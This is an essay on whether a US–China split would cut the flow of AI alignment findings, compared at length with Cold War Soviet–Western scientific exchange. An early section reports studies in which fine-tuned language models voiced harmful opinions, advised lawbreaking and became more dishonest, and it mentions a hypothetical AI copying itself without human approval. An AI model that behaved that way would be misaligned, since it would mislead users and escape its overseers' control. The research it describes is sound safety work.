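# Would a geopolitical split fragment alignment research? What kept Cold War science connected

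## What would a split between American and Chinese AI research cut?

Most of the organisations that build the leading AI systems are American or Chinese. Their researchers read one another's papers, sometimes write papers together, and download one another's models. Their governments treat AI as a strategic technology, and Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. This rivalry could lead to a split, meaning a lasting cut, partial or complete, in the movement of papers, people, models and money between the two AI sectors. A split might interrupt alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend and of detecting when they do not. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey from Peking University, defines it similarly, as making AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values". It is hard to test in advance whether alignment research could survive a split,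 but American and Soviet science were split for more than four decades, and historians and economists have studied what still passed between them.

### One safety finding, and why it mattered in both countries

A safety finding is any result that helps a developer make an AI system safer, whether a method, a warning, a test or a report of an accident. One warning from 2025 concerns fine-tuning, the common practice of training a finished language model a little further on examples of a single task. Betley and colleagues, a Western team, fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, then asked them about unrelated subjects. The models expressed disturbing opinions and advised breaking the law, an effect the team named emergent misalignment. The finding matters to anyone who fine-tunes models, because a flaw in a narrow set of examples can cause bad behaviour in areas nobody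 thought to check.

Chinese researchers took up the result within months. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), at Shanghai AI Laboratory and three Chinese universities, tested whether the effect extends to lying. They used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and study. They fine-tuned one of these, Llama, from the American company Meta, on flawed code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice. They then compared its answers to plain questions with its answers to the same questions under pressure to lie. On the test's disinformation questions, the honesty score dropped from 71.2 to 36.8 after training on flawed code. Training on wrong mathematics did not lower the score on those questions, though it did on others. The team also mixed a little bad medical advice into ordinary training data. When 1% of the examples were bad, honesty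 fell by 8% in Llama and by 25% in Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are small models, but a Chinese developer who had seen only the Llama figure would have underestimated the problem in Qwen.

By February 2026, the laboratory's recurring risk report covered emergent misalignment. That edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), assesses eight models from Chinese companies and five from American ones. It calls AI safety "a global public good", meaning something everyone can use without leaving less for others. Research into the cause of emergent misalignment has also used Chinese models. The experiments in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) use Alibaba's Qwen to test whether fine-tuning on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training.

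AI products cross the border as well as papers. Gordon (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that in one week of July 2026, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens (the pieces of text providers use to measure usage) that American firms bought through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. That figure covers one week on one marketplace, and the share across the American economy is probably much lower. But Gordon also names Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash as users of Chinese models, along with Cursor, whose coding model Composer 2 is built on Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. If only Chinese researchers knew of a weakness in Kimi, American programmers could be exposed to that weakness without knowing it.

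Harm could also spread across borders without any trade. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, imagine a technique that reliably reduces the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval. A state that had such a technique might well want its rival to have it too, since a runaway system in one country could cause harm in the other.

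### Divergence, duplication and ignorance

The restrictions in force so far amount to a partial split. In November 2026, the American government issued rules to limit remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). As of that October, it had not banned Chinese open-weight models outright and was relying on narrower steps such as bans on government purchases (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A complete split would be hard to achieve because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), and no government can call back the copies.

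People who warn that a split would "fragment" research may mean different things. One is divergence, in which two research communities come to work on different questions or use different methods. If American groups concentrated on the internal workings of models while Chinese groups tested behaviour from outside, this would be a division of labour, and possibly a good one, as long as they still shared results. Another is duplication, in which two communities make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. This wastes effort, but both sides end up with the finding, and two independent discoveries are more convincing than one.

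It is worse when one side has a finding and the other never learns of it. If word of emergent misalignment had never reached Shanghai, Chinese developers might have kept fine-tuning models on flawed code without knowing the consequences, and American companies might then have built products on those models.

### Five conditions for crossing a border

A safety finding does some good on the other side of a border only if it meets five conditions.

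1. Someone releases it. Companies hold results back for commercial reasons and governments for reasons of security. Bucknall and colleagues note that tests of whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive information. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, which is a motive for keeping them from a rival.
2. The other side can obtain it. A paper on an open website meets this condition at once. A finding about a model that foreigners cannot use meets it only in part, because they can read the paper but cannot repeat the experiment. In 2026, Gordon reports, American officials briefly cut off some foreign users from two of Anthropic's models.
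3. The other side can read it. Few American scientists knew Russian, and Cold War governments and publishers paid for translation on a large scale. Hu and colleagues wrote in English, but an accident report in Chinese would need a translator.
4. The other side notices it and trusts it. Researchers published 3.5 million science and engineering articles in 2024, according to American government figures that the Association of American Universities cites, and nobody can follow more than a sliver of that. A reader who does come across a rival's finding may still suspect propaganda or careless work.
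5. The other side can put it to use. Some of what a laboratory knows is tacit knowledge, know-how that written instructions do not convey and that people pass on by working together. Equipment matters as well, since a method that needs chips the other side cannot buy is of little help to it.

A finding does not spread if it fails any one of the five conditions. Translation does nothing for a secret result, and a visit by a foreign expert does little for a laboratory that lacks the machines. Emergent misalignment easily met all five. The paper was open and in English, and any team with a modest amount of computing power could check the effect on a model it had downloaded.

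### How researchers measure the flow

Researchers can't directly observe ideas crossing a border, so they mainly track citations, papers with authors in both countries, translations, and the movement of people.

Each trace is evidence of a different step in how research spreads. A count of translations shows what the other side could have read, but not whether anyone read it. Joint papers are good evidence of contact, but they don't show who learned what from whom, and the totals depend on the counting method. When statisticians measure collaboration, they usually count a paper with three Chinese authors and one American as one whole joint paper for each country, but when they measure national output, they credit the United States with a quarter of it.

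The number of people who travel matters most for tacit knowledge. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025) opens its review of the subject with a remark by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer: "The best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person." But the number of travellers responds slowly to politics. In the American–Soviet exchanges, it trailed political events by about two years, according to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. Relations began to thaw in 1969, but the number of American participants in 1971 was the second lowest up to that time, and it did not rise substantially until 1973.

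For citations the standard measure is the relative citation index. It is the share of country A's citations that go to country B, divided by B's share of all the world's papers. A value of 1 is the rate one would expect if A's researchers paid no attention to nationality. Here is a made-up case in which A publishes 30% of the world's papers and B publishes 20%:

| Cited country | Share of world papers | Share of A's citations | Relative citation index |
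|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 30% | 60% | 60 ÷ 30 = 2.0 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 |
| All others | 50% | 30% | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 |

Researchers in A cite B half as often as the size of B's output would predict, and they also cite everyone else less than expected. If each index is multiplied by the cited country's share of world papers, the results always add up to 1 (here 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3). A country that favours its own papers must therefore have an average index below 1 for foreign papers.

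The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Relative citation index for 15 largest producing regions, countries, or economies* (2023), which covers all of science and engineering in 2020, shows that all fifteen countries cite their own papers disproportionately. American papers cited Chinese ones at 0.48, and Chinese papers cited American ones at 0.74. American papers cited those of Japan, a close ally, at 0.52, so the low American figure for China is not by itself a sign of political estrangement. An index below 1 is weak evidence of a split. A change over time, or a contrast between otherwise similar pairs of countries, is better evidence.

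Citation counts also miss much of the practical use of research. Tunguz recounts that when Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, a developer took a few hours to discover that the model was built on Kimi, a link that no citation count would have shown. Secret use is even harder to see, since informants' reports don't appear in citation indexes. Ganguli and MacGarvie describe work by the economists Glitz and Meyersson, who found that information from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 narrowed the productivity gap between East and West German industry.

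According to the *Technical Appendix* of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the center's source database includes only publications with an English title and abstract and leaves out working papers. The missing working papers matter for AI, where researchers commonly post results online long before formal publication. The center also explains that authors tend to prefer citing work in their native language.

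Different measures of separation between American and Chinese AI research can give different results. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) found in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* that American and Chinese AI researchers cite each other and write together less than expected from their output, while *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports little evidence of separation in patent citations. A low rate of citation between the two countries could mean that their researchers work on different questions or that they don't know of each other's work.

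### The Cold War in dates

The dates below come mainly from the historian Doel (2025), in *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*.

- Until 1953, contact was scarce. An American scientist who wanted to consult a Soviet colleague had to find one by reading Soviet publications in a library. The scientist's university, the State Department, the colleague's employer and the Soviet authorities then all had to approve the meeting. Letters could take months.
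- From about 1955, relations opened. Stalin had died in 1953 and censorship eased under Nikita Khrushchev. Research libraries began to circulate books and journals, and Soviet scientists joined international unions and took part in the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of observations. In January 1958 the two governments signed the Lacy–Zarubin agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges, which, as Becker Medical Library's *Comrades in Science* notes, they were to renew every two years. The interacademy exchange, a programme of scientific visits between the two national academies of sciences, followed in 1959. It grew from 20 visits a year to hundreds.
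- In May 1972, at a summit in Moscow, the two sides signed a series of science and technology agreements. Under the one on environmental protection, their scientists were soon working together on climate, pollution, earthquakes and wildlife.
- In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The general exchange agreement came up for renewal in 1980 and the United States let it expire, according to Phillips (1986), in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, a critical report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. American scientists argued over whether to stay away. The academy visits and the environmental work continued, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev revived the general agreement at their Geneva summit in 1985.
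- In 1991 the Soviet Union came to an end. Russian institutes lost their funding and many scientists emigrated, a good number of them to the United States.

A split today would cut ties that already exist in joint papers, university departments and commercial products, whereas American and Soviet scientists began with almost no contact and built it up. China also plays a far larger part in AI research than the Soviet Union did in world science. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), China's share of AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025. Governments controlled most of the channels between Soviet and American science, but private companies now hold many of the safety findings, and some of them publish models that anyone can download.

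## How much did Soviet and Western scientists read and cite each other?

Few Soviet and Western scientists ever met, so most of what they knew of each other's work came from journals. Hollings (2016), in *Scientific Communication Across the Iron Curtain*, concludes that physical access to publications was generally good in both directions. Western scientists had more trouble with language, and Soviet scientists' main problems were bureaucratic.

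Each country as a whole probably had better access to the other side's research than its individual scientists did. After Stalin's death, research libraries on the two sides exchanged books and journals, but Soviet authors published a good deal in local journals that often never reached a Western library. A Western journal could arrive in Moscow and still take a long time to reach the person who needed it.

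### How a Western journal reached a Soviet reader

From the early 1950s until the mid-1970s, according to *Information Transfer in Soviet Science and Engineering* (Parrott 1981), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, the Soviet state bought foreign books and some periodicals and sent them directly to users after censors connected with the central post office had checked them. For many other journals, it bought one copy, which went to VINITI, the national institute for scientific information. Secret police officials stationed there cut out anything they suspected of being subversive. VINITI then pasted the issue back together, printed copies and sent them to subscribing institutes. It reproduced about 500 titles this way in 1970, and the process took at least six months on average.

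The copying saved money as well as keeping out unwelcome ideas. The Soviet Union was short of hard currency, the money foreign sellers would accept, and one copied subscription could replace hundreds. Soviet libraries and VINITI received 11,273 foreign scientific and technical series in 1972, and Parrott estimates that they went without at least 11,000 others. He doubts that this did great harm, because most of what researchers find useful appears in a small fraction of journals. He blames most of the trouble on how journals were distributed inside the country.

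Distribution of Western journals got worse after the Soviet Union joined the international copyright convention in 1973, because VINITI had to stop copying whole journals without the publishers' consent. *Science* agreed to a royalty of about $5,500 a year for 700 to 800 Soviet subscriptions, and its managing editor knew of no other publisher that had accepted such terms. Direct subscriptions for 800 institutions would have cost about $72,000. Prices were also rising, and the main library of the Academy of Sciences cut more than 900 foreign subscriptions between 1975 and 1977. The academies set aside money for machines to copy single articles, but nobody bought the machines.

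Soviet authors cited foreign work late in some fields and almost on time in others. In physical chemistry articles from the mid-1960s, the foreign works cited were on average only a third of a year older than the domestic ones. The gap was almost two and a half years in general metallurgy and four and a half in optics. Censorship and copying can't fully explain the longer delays, since the chemists depended on the same system. The figures are still evidence against an assumption that Parrott found common among American officials, that the Soviet Union absorbed published American research at once. A delay of several years could be as bad as a ban for an AI safety finding, because developers might have replaced the model by the time a warning about it arrived.

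Soviet citation of foreign work also varied by location. According to Parrott, the Soviet researcher O. M. Sichivitsa examined ten years of Soviet journals and found that articles published in three major science centres cited 63 foreign sources for every 100 domestic ones, while those published in outlying cities cited 30. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of institute that published outside the centres, but a mid-1970s survey of chemists suggests that access to foreign literature also mattered. Outside Moscow and Leningrad, 53% of the chemists relied on copies from VINITI, compared with 22% in those two cities.

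### What the Soviet state let out

The state controlled outgoing work more tightly. Borjas and Doran (2012) write in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that the authorities opened every letter between Soviet and American mathematicians, and that authors needed special permission to publish abroad. They quote the memoir of a Soviet mathematician, Polyak, who recalls that when a colleague named Tsypkin received a letter from an American reader of one of his papers in the late 1940s, the security police summoned him, investigated him at length and came close to arresting him. Polyak describes 1955 to 1970 as the least oppressive years, and the period that followed as one of stagnation.

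Fear had shaped Soviet publishing habits well before the Cold War. In 1936 the Soviet press attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost only in Russian and in Soviet journals.

Soviet scientists outside mathematics also published mostly in Soviet journals. According to The Scientist's *Are Soviet Scientists Publishing Abroad?*, only 17% of the Soviet articles in a large citation database in 1984 had appeared in non-Soviet journals, not counting English translations of Soviet ones. The share was the same in 1987, with Gorbachev's reforms under way. Publishing at home also took paperwork, as a Soviet journal would not consider a paper without a formal letter from the director of the author's institute.

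### Garfield's count of the citations

Eugene Garfield's *Russian Journal References and Citations in the Science Citation Index Databank* (1974), written for an American–Soviet symposium at Yale, measured how often Russian journals cited others and how often others cited them. It used the *Science Citation Index*, which recorded every work cited in the articles of the journals it covered. Garfield ran the Institute for Scientific Information, which produced the index. "Russian" was library shorthand that also included a few other Slavic journals and the English editions of Soviet journals that Western publishers produced.

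He used citations from the last quarter of 1969 and all of 1972. For each period, he ranked the 75 journals that cited Russian journals most often and the 75 that Russian journals cited most often. Russian journals appear in both lists because they cited one another heavily.

| List of 75 journals | Year | Non-Russian journals in the list | Their share of the list's citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest citers of Russian journals | 1969 | 32 | 17% |
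| Heaviest citers of Russian journals | 1972 | 17 | 15% |
| Journals that Russian journals cited most | 1969 | 36 | 59% |
| Journals that Russian journals cited most | 1972 | 35 | 77% |

Among the 75 journals that cited Russian journals most in 1969, non-Russian journals made 17% of the citations. Among the 75 journals that Russian journals cited most, non-Russian journals received 59% of the citations. These lists are not enough to calculate the share of Western papers that cited Soviet work.

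Russian journals supplied about 7% of the articles in the 1972 index. Non-Russian journals made 15% of the citations to Russian journals and received 77% of the citations in Russian journals. If authors had ignored nationality, both figures would have been about 93%.

The same shares allow a rough comparison of the two flows. For every 100 citations that Russian journals made to one another in 1969, they made about 144 to foreign journals (59 ÷ 41) and received about 20 from them (17 ÷ 83), a ratio of about seven to one. The 1972 shares give a ratio of nineteen to one. If authors ignored nationality, the flows would be about equal, regardless of the two communities' sizes.

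### How far to trust the numbers

Garfield warned that translated journals distorted his citation counts. Most articles in the English editions of Soviet journals cited their Russian originals, and the index recorded each of these as a citation even though nobody had used the work. Some editions also listed every Soviet reference twice, as the original and as the translation. The average article received only 1.7 citations a year, so one false citation could greatly inflate its count. Garfield merged the records of each original with its translation and removed the false citations he could identify. He thought finding the rest might require someone to go through thousands of bibliographies.

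The phantom citations all run from one Russian journal to another, so they make both non-Russian shares look too small. They inflate the same Russian total on each side of the calculation, so they cancel out of the seven-to-one ratio and could not have produced the imbalance.

Changes in the index are harder to deal with. It covered 53 Russian journals in 1969 and 83 in 1972, and the added journals probably pushed some Western ones off the list of heaviest citers. Garfield expected the additions also to raise the share of Russian citations in the list of journals that Russian journals cited most, but that share fell from 41% to 23%. He could not fully explain the drop, though he noticed that *Nature* had climbed from 28th to 13th on that list and the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* from outside the top 75 to 15th, which he took as a sign that Soviet research was moving towards biology.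 That may be right, but a drop of eighteen points in three years is hard to explain as a change in what Soviet scientists read, especially when one figure comes from three months of data and the other from a full year.

The cut-off at 75 journals probably exaggerates the imbalance, because Western citations of Soviet work were likely spread thinly across many journals that cited too little of it to make the list. Sichivitsa's count, which does not depend on the American index, gives 63 foreign sources per 100 domestic ones, far below Garfield's 144. Using her figure instead of his lowers the 1969 ratio to about three to one. The imbalance still appears to run in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

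Other Cold War studies found results in the same direction. Narin and Carpenter (1975), in *National publication and citation comparisons*, found that in 1972 the Soviet Union published more scientific papers than any country except the United States. Yet among the six leading countries, Soviet and French papers were the least cited. Narin and Carpenter's citation data came from the same index, so its gaps would have affected their results too. *The adequacy of the science citation index (SCI) as an indicator* judged the index excellent for the core of the physical and biological sciences, but found that its coverage differed from that of other sources, particularly for journals from countries with non-Roman alphabets.

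For *The Russians Are Coming!*, a later essay on the most-cited Soviet scientists of 1973–1988, Garfield (1990) asked the Soviet biochemist Zhores Medvedev, by then working in London, to look over the names. Medvedev noticed that most of the scientists owed their citations mainly to Soviet publications, with very few from American or other Western journals.

### Language, secrecy, quality or habit?

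The imbalance outlasted the Soviet Union. In the 2020 figures that Ganguli and MacGarvie reprint, American papers cited Russian ones at a relative citation index of 0.11, about a ninth of the expected rate, while Russian papers cited American ones at 0.75. The fourteen other large producers of research cited Russian papers at rates between 0.11 and 0.21, including China at 0.13 and Iran at 0.17, so hostility between Washington and Moscow can't be the main cause.

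Language is the obvious explanation for the Cold War figures, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. Soviet scientists wanted foreign journals and could evidently read them. In a 1974 sample of requests to VINITI for copies of articles in electrical and power engineering, 81% of the journals requested were in English, French or German. Few American scientists could read Russian. But in Garfield's data, all but six of the 53 Russian journals in the 1969 index were there in translation, and non-Russian journals still accounted for only 17% of the citations from the heaviest citers. Western scientists also seem to have neglected French papers about as much as Russian ones, though they were far more likely to know French. Language may still have some effect today, since a Russian-language paper with an English abstract counts towards Russia's output even if few foreigners can read the rest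 of it.

Secrecy kept work out of the journals. Medvedev told Garfield that many prominent nuclear physicists could not publish even in Soviet journals, and that some secret institutes had only a post-office box number for a name. Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet nuclear physicist, was hardly known in the field to anyone who relied on the journals. A missing address also meant that a foreign reader had nowhere to send a question. Secrecy explains why there was less Soviet work to cite, but it does much less to explain why foreigners neglected the papers that did appear, which is what a relative citation index measures.

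The quality of Soviet work may have affected how often it was cited. *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science* (Pendlebury, 1990) reports that Soviet scientists complained most about a shortage of laboratory equipment and computers. Medvedev thought that Soviet physics had lost its leading place since the 1960s because it lacked modern computers. If poor equipment were the main problem, theorists should have suffered least, and there is some sign of that. The physicist A. M. Polyakov, of the Landau Institute for Theoretical Physics in Moscow, received about 4,000 citations for 20 papers, but he was an exception. The average for Garfield's top hundred was about 23 citations per paper. Quality is also hard to separate from place of publication. The most-cited Soviet papers fell into two groups, one in Soviet journals that Soviet scientists cited and another in international journals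 that foreigners cited. Soviet scientists may have sent their best work abroad, or work of the same quality may have found more readers there.

Soviet citing habits make the comparison even harder to interpret. Medvedev called it "nearly compulsory" to cite the classics and influential people. He thought that the cardiologist Evgeny Chazov received many of his 1988 citations because he was minister of health, and that journal editors were cited for similar reasons. Such citations make the Soviet literature look more inward-looking than it was, and they lower the foreign share of citations to any heavily cited Soviet author.

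The best evidence on why foreigners neglected Soviet papers comes from the years after 1991, when many Soviet scientists moved to the United States. Ganguli and MacGarvie describe an earlier study by Ganguli, which found that these émigrés increased citations to Soviet-era work. Some of the extra citations may have come from the émigrés themselves. But the papers had not become better or easier to read, so part of the earlier neglect must have come from a lack of people who knew the work and could point others to it. A Chinese safety finding could be neglected for the same reason, even if its authors published it in English on an open website.

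## What did the translation programmes achieve?

A more immediate reason American scientists in the 1940s knew so little Soviet work was that hardly any of them could read Russian. A 1948 study found that a third of non-English scientific papers were in Russian, according to Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017), an account of research by the Princeton historian Michael Gordin. That share seemed sure to rise, because the Communist Party had ordered Soviet scientists to publish in Russian. In 1947, only 17 American high schools taught it.

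Russian scientists had suffered from the language barrier for much longer. In the nineteenth century, Dmitri Mendeleev sent a short version of his work on the periodic table to a German journal. In the interview *Monoglot Empire* (Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2015), Gordin explains that the editors mistranslated the Russian word for "periodicity" as "stepwise", which made it look as if Mendeleev had missed the central idea. The German chemist Lothar Meyer soon published his own findings in a more prestigious journal and presented Mendeleev's as having helped him reach them. The dispute over credit soured relations between the two men for years.

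During the Cold War, Americans tried teaching scientists to read Russian, programming computers to translate it, and paying people to translate entire journals.

### Russian lessons and translating computers

By the 1940s, many American scientists believed that "technical Russian" was much easier to learn than Russian as a whole. Scientific prose had fewer verb tenses and a limited vocabulary, so a chemist might learn to get through a Soviet chemistry paper without being able to read a novel. George Znamensky began a weekly seminar on this principle at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1942. In 1958, the chemist Irving Bengelsdorf presented a twelve-week television course, *Basic Russian for Technical Reading*. He expected about 250 scientists in upstate New York to follow it, but more than 10,000 people watched regularly. The course clearly attracted interest, but the size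 of its audience is weak evidence that many viewers could read a Soviet paper by the end.

Warren Weaver, who directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, thought computers could translate Russian articles. Computers had helped to break codes in the Second World War, and in a 1949 memorandum he proposed treating a Russian article as an English one "coded in some strange symbols". He sponsored the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in 1952. Léon Dostert, the head of Georgetown University's language institute, was sceptical when he arrived, but the conference changed his mind, and he persuaded IBM to work with him.

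An IBM 701 computer translated Russian sentences into English at a public demonstration in January 1954, an event that Gordin, in *The dostoevsky machine in Georgetown*, treats as the start of machine translation as a public phenomenon. Operators entered the sentences on punch cards, and the computer printed the translations. One came out correctly as "Processing improves the quality of crude oil." IBM boasted of a speed of two and a half lines per second. But the program had only 250 Russian words and six rules of syntax, and the organisers could use only sentences that stayed within that vocabulary. The demonstration therefore did not show how well the machine would translate an ordinary Soviet paper.

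Dostert was good at winning government grants, and he kept promising that a few more years of concentrated work would be enough. Gordin's *The forgetting and rediscovery of soviet machine translation* describes a Soviet boom from about 1955 to 1965, in open competition with the American one. In 1966, a report from the American National Academy of Sciences concluded that paying human translators would be far cheaper than continuing the research. Government patrons had already lost patience, and the American field collapsed soon afterwards. Interest took two decades to revive. The report was probably right about costs in 1966, when human translation was already working and making a profit.

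### Whole journals in English

That alternative was cover-to-cover translation, which means translating every article in every issue of a foreign journal. Nobody has to guess which articles will matter, but the publisher pays to translate many that few people will read.

Earl Maxwell Coleman found a way to translate Soviet journals cheaply. His company, Consultants Bureau, had started by translating German technical documents that the Allies captured at the end of the war, and it turned to Soviet journals when that market ran out. He paid translators $4 per thousand words, while the usual rate was $12. According to Physics Today, the low rate attracted only people who worked fast enough to live on it, and Coleman could offer them steady work.

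The American Institute of Physics began publishing translations in 1955 with a large grant from the National Science Foundation, the government agency that funds basic research. The first was *Soviet Physics—JETP*, an English edition of the Soviet *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Physics*. It was immediately popular with subscribers, and the institute added smaller journals. The translation was cost-effective when the Soviet journal ran to 1,500 pages a year, but by 1965 it ran to 4,500. In the late 1950s, the institute began passing the work to Coleman's translators, and by 1968 his company was producing all of its translated journals.

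Coleman's rate was a third of the usual one and the journal had tripled in size, so translating 4,500 pages at his rate cost as much as translating 1,500 pages at the standard rate. Without cheap translators, the programme would have needed a much larger subsidy or had to start choosing which articles to translate.

These journals let English-speaking physicists read Alexei Abrikosov and Lev Gor'kov, pioneers in the theory of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Translation also made Soviet science easier to find. Garfield reported that in 1961 the *Science Citation Index* covered ten Russian journals, all in the original Russian. By 1966, it covered 35 and used the English edition for all but one.

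The new editions also caused some confusion. Garfield complained that publishers renamed the journals. *Soviet Physics—JETP*, for example, was neither the title of the Russian journal nor a translation of it. An American, he wrote, would be dumbfounded to find the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called "Amerikanskaya Meditsina JAMA" in a Soviet periodical. A reader with a reference to the Russian original might not have realised that an English version was available.

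### Did Western scientists use the translations?

Western journals made only a small share of the citations to Soviet journals, but that doesn't show that the translations failed, since the share might have been smaller without them. In 1974, Garfield thought nobody could yet give more than a subjective opinion on how well the translations worked. But he proposed a way to look for one of their weaknesses, delay, since most translated journals came out long after the originals.

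His test starts from a regularity in the index. Every year, about 30% of all citations went to work that was one to three years old, however many journals the index covered. If Western readers depended on late translations, citations to Soviet journals should depart from that figure. Suppose an American would normally have cited a 1969 paper in 1972, when it was three years old. If the translation takes a year, the citation arrives in 1973 and falls outside the range. Garfield looked up five Soviet journals that had English editions, using data for 1972:

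| Journal, by its English title | Share of citations to work one to three years old |
|---|---|
| *Soviet Physics—JETP* | 38% |
| *Industrial Laboratory* | 36% |
| *Soviet Physics Uspekhi* | 35% |
| *Soviet Physics Acoustics* | 25% |
| *Journal of Inorganic Chemistry* | 24% |
| All journals in the index | about 30% |

Three of the five are above the norm and two are below. Garfield did not say whether a delay should raise or lower the figure, and he warned that only a much larger statistical study could show whether the differences meant anything. He had gathered the data for anyone who wanted to do such a study.

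Even a larger study of this kind might not settle the matter. Physicists may cite newer work than inorganic chemists do, so each Soviet journal needs to be compared with Western journals in the same field, not with the whole index. If an author reads the 1970 translation of a 1969 paper and cites it by the translation's date, the citation data won't show the delay. The English editions also automatically cited their own Russian originals, which would have been recent, and this could raise the share of recent citations.

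The largest problem with Garfield's percentages is that they do not separate Western citations from Soviet ones. Most citations to Soviet journals came from other Soviet journals, whose authors read the originals. The figures therefore probably reflect Soviet reading habits more than Western ones, and they provide hardly any evidence about whether translations arrived too late to be useful.

Garfield also suspected that Soviet articles had more influence in foreign journals than they would have had in Russian ones. Kirchik, Gingras and Larivière (2012) later found something similar for Russian papers from 1993 to 2010, in *Changes in Publication Languages and Citation Practices*. Papers that Russians wrote in English for foreign journals gained more international visibility than translations of domestic journals did. Some of that advantage may come from selection, if authors sent their best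 work abroad, and some from the foreign journals' reputation. Most Soviet authors during the Cold War could not choose to publish abroad, so translation was their realistic route to Western readers, even if it was the weaker one.

### How a Soviet theory reached the stealth designers

Citation counts are a poor way to follow a single idea, but historians and participants have traced one. The young physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev joined the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute in 1954. His task was to work out how radar waves scatter from complicated objects such as missiles and aircraft, as he recalls in *50 Лет Физической Теории Дифракции (ФТД)* (Ufimtsev, 2018), a lecture on the fiftieth anniversary of his theory.

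A radar wave drives electric currents in a metal surface, and those currents send out waves of their own, which the radar receives as an echo. The standard method, physical optics, treated each illuminated patch of the surface as part of an infinite flat plate and assumed that there was no current in the shadow. This works badly near sharp edges. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, split the true current j into two parts:

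j = j⁰ + j¹

Here j⁰ is the current that physical optics predicts, and j¹ is the extra current that appears wherever the surface departs from a flat plane, especially within about a wavelength of an edge. Nobody had a formula for j¹ on a real missile, but physicists already had an exact solution for waves striking an infinite wedge. Ufimtsev subtracted the contribution of j⁰ from that solution, which left the waves that j¹ produces. He then treated every short piece of an object's edge as the edge of a wedge, added up the pieces' contributions, and added the total to the physical optics result. In one comparison with measurements, physical optics gave an echo up to 1,000 times too weak, while his theory agreed reasonably well.

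Ufimtsev published the central idea in a Soviet physics journal in 1957 and the book in Moscow in 1962. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division produced an English translation in 1971, with no restriction on who could read it. According to *Denys Overholser* (2026), Lockheed Martin's tribute to one of its engineers, Overholser came across a translated Soviet physics paper in the mid-1970s and saw that he could calculate an aircraft's radar reflections before it was built. He turned the idea into a computer program, ECHO 1, which shaped the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to go into service.

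A company's tribute to its own engineer may be biased, but the historian Peter Westwick also writes, in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), that the theory reached American designers through an Air Force programme for translating Soviet technical literature. He says engineers at Northrop, which built the B-2 bomber, were especially quick to see its importance. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's stealth work, called the theory "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology", as quoted in the National Security Archive's collection of stealth documents. Rich's memoir dates the Soviet publication to 1966, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*, but the Air Force translation gives 1962.

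Ufimtsev's theory reached the West despite the secrecy around him. The Soviet authorities kept his institute's missile work secret but let him publish the mathematics. He says he gained the right to talk about the institute only in recent years, after books about it had appeared openly in Moscow.

The translation of Ufimtsev's book helped partly because American researchers could recognise what it offered and had computers to carry out the very long calculations. The US military had funded research on radar scattering since the 1950s, especially at universities in Michigan and Ohio, and Northrop had set up its own group of radar theorists in the early 1960s. Ufimtsev also followed American publications on scattering. It is hard to say how much longer stealth would have taken to develop without him, though Westwick counts his theory as a major contribution.

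Generalising from this famous success is also risky. Historians have little reason to write about translated reports that nobody read. The translation came fourteen years after the first Soviet article, and an engineer used it some years after that. The theory was still valid because the way waves scatter from a wedge doesn't change, but a warning about a particular AI model would go out of date sooner. The Air Force was also looking for military advantage. A government has an obvious motive to search its rival's literature for weapons research, but it may search less hard for warnings about faults that its own developers don't know their systems have.

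### Western books in communist countries

Publishers translated few American papers into Russian, because many Soviet scientists already knew English well. They did translate books, but the Soviet state controlled which ones appeared. Its representatives abroad looked through tens of thousands of new titles a year, bought the most important and sent them home. To translate one, a publisher normally needed official approval and at least two recommendations from specialists or scholarly institutions.

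The economists Abramitzky and Sin (2014), in *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, measured how translation changed when this system collapsed. They collected records of 789,315 translations from 1980 to 2000 from a Unesco bibliography, which draws on national libraries' records of the books publishers must deposit with them. They compared the years before 1991 with the years from 1991 onwards in thirteen formerly communist countries, then subtracted the change in Western Europe over the same period to account for general growth in translation.

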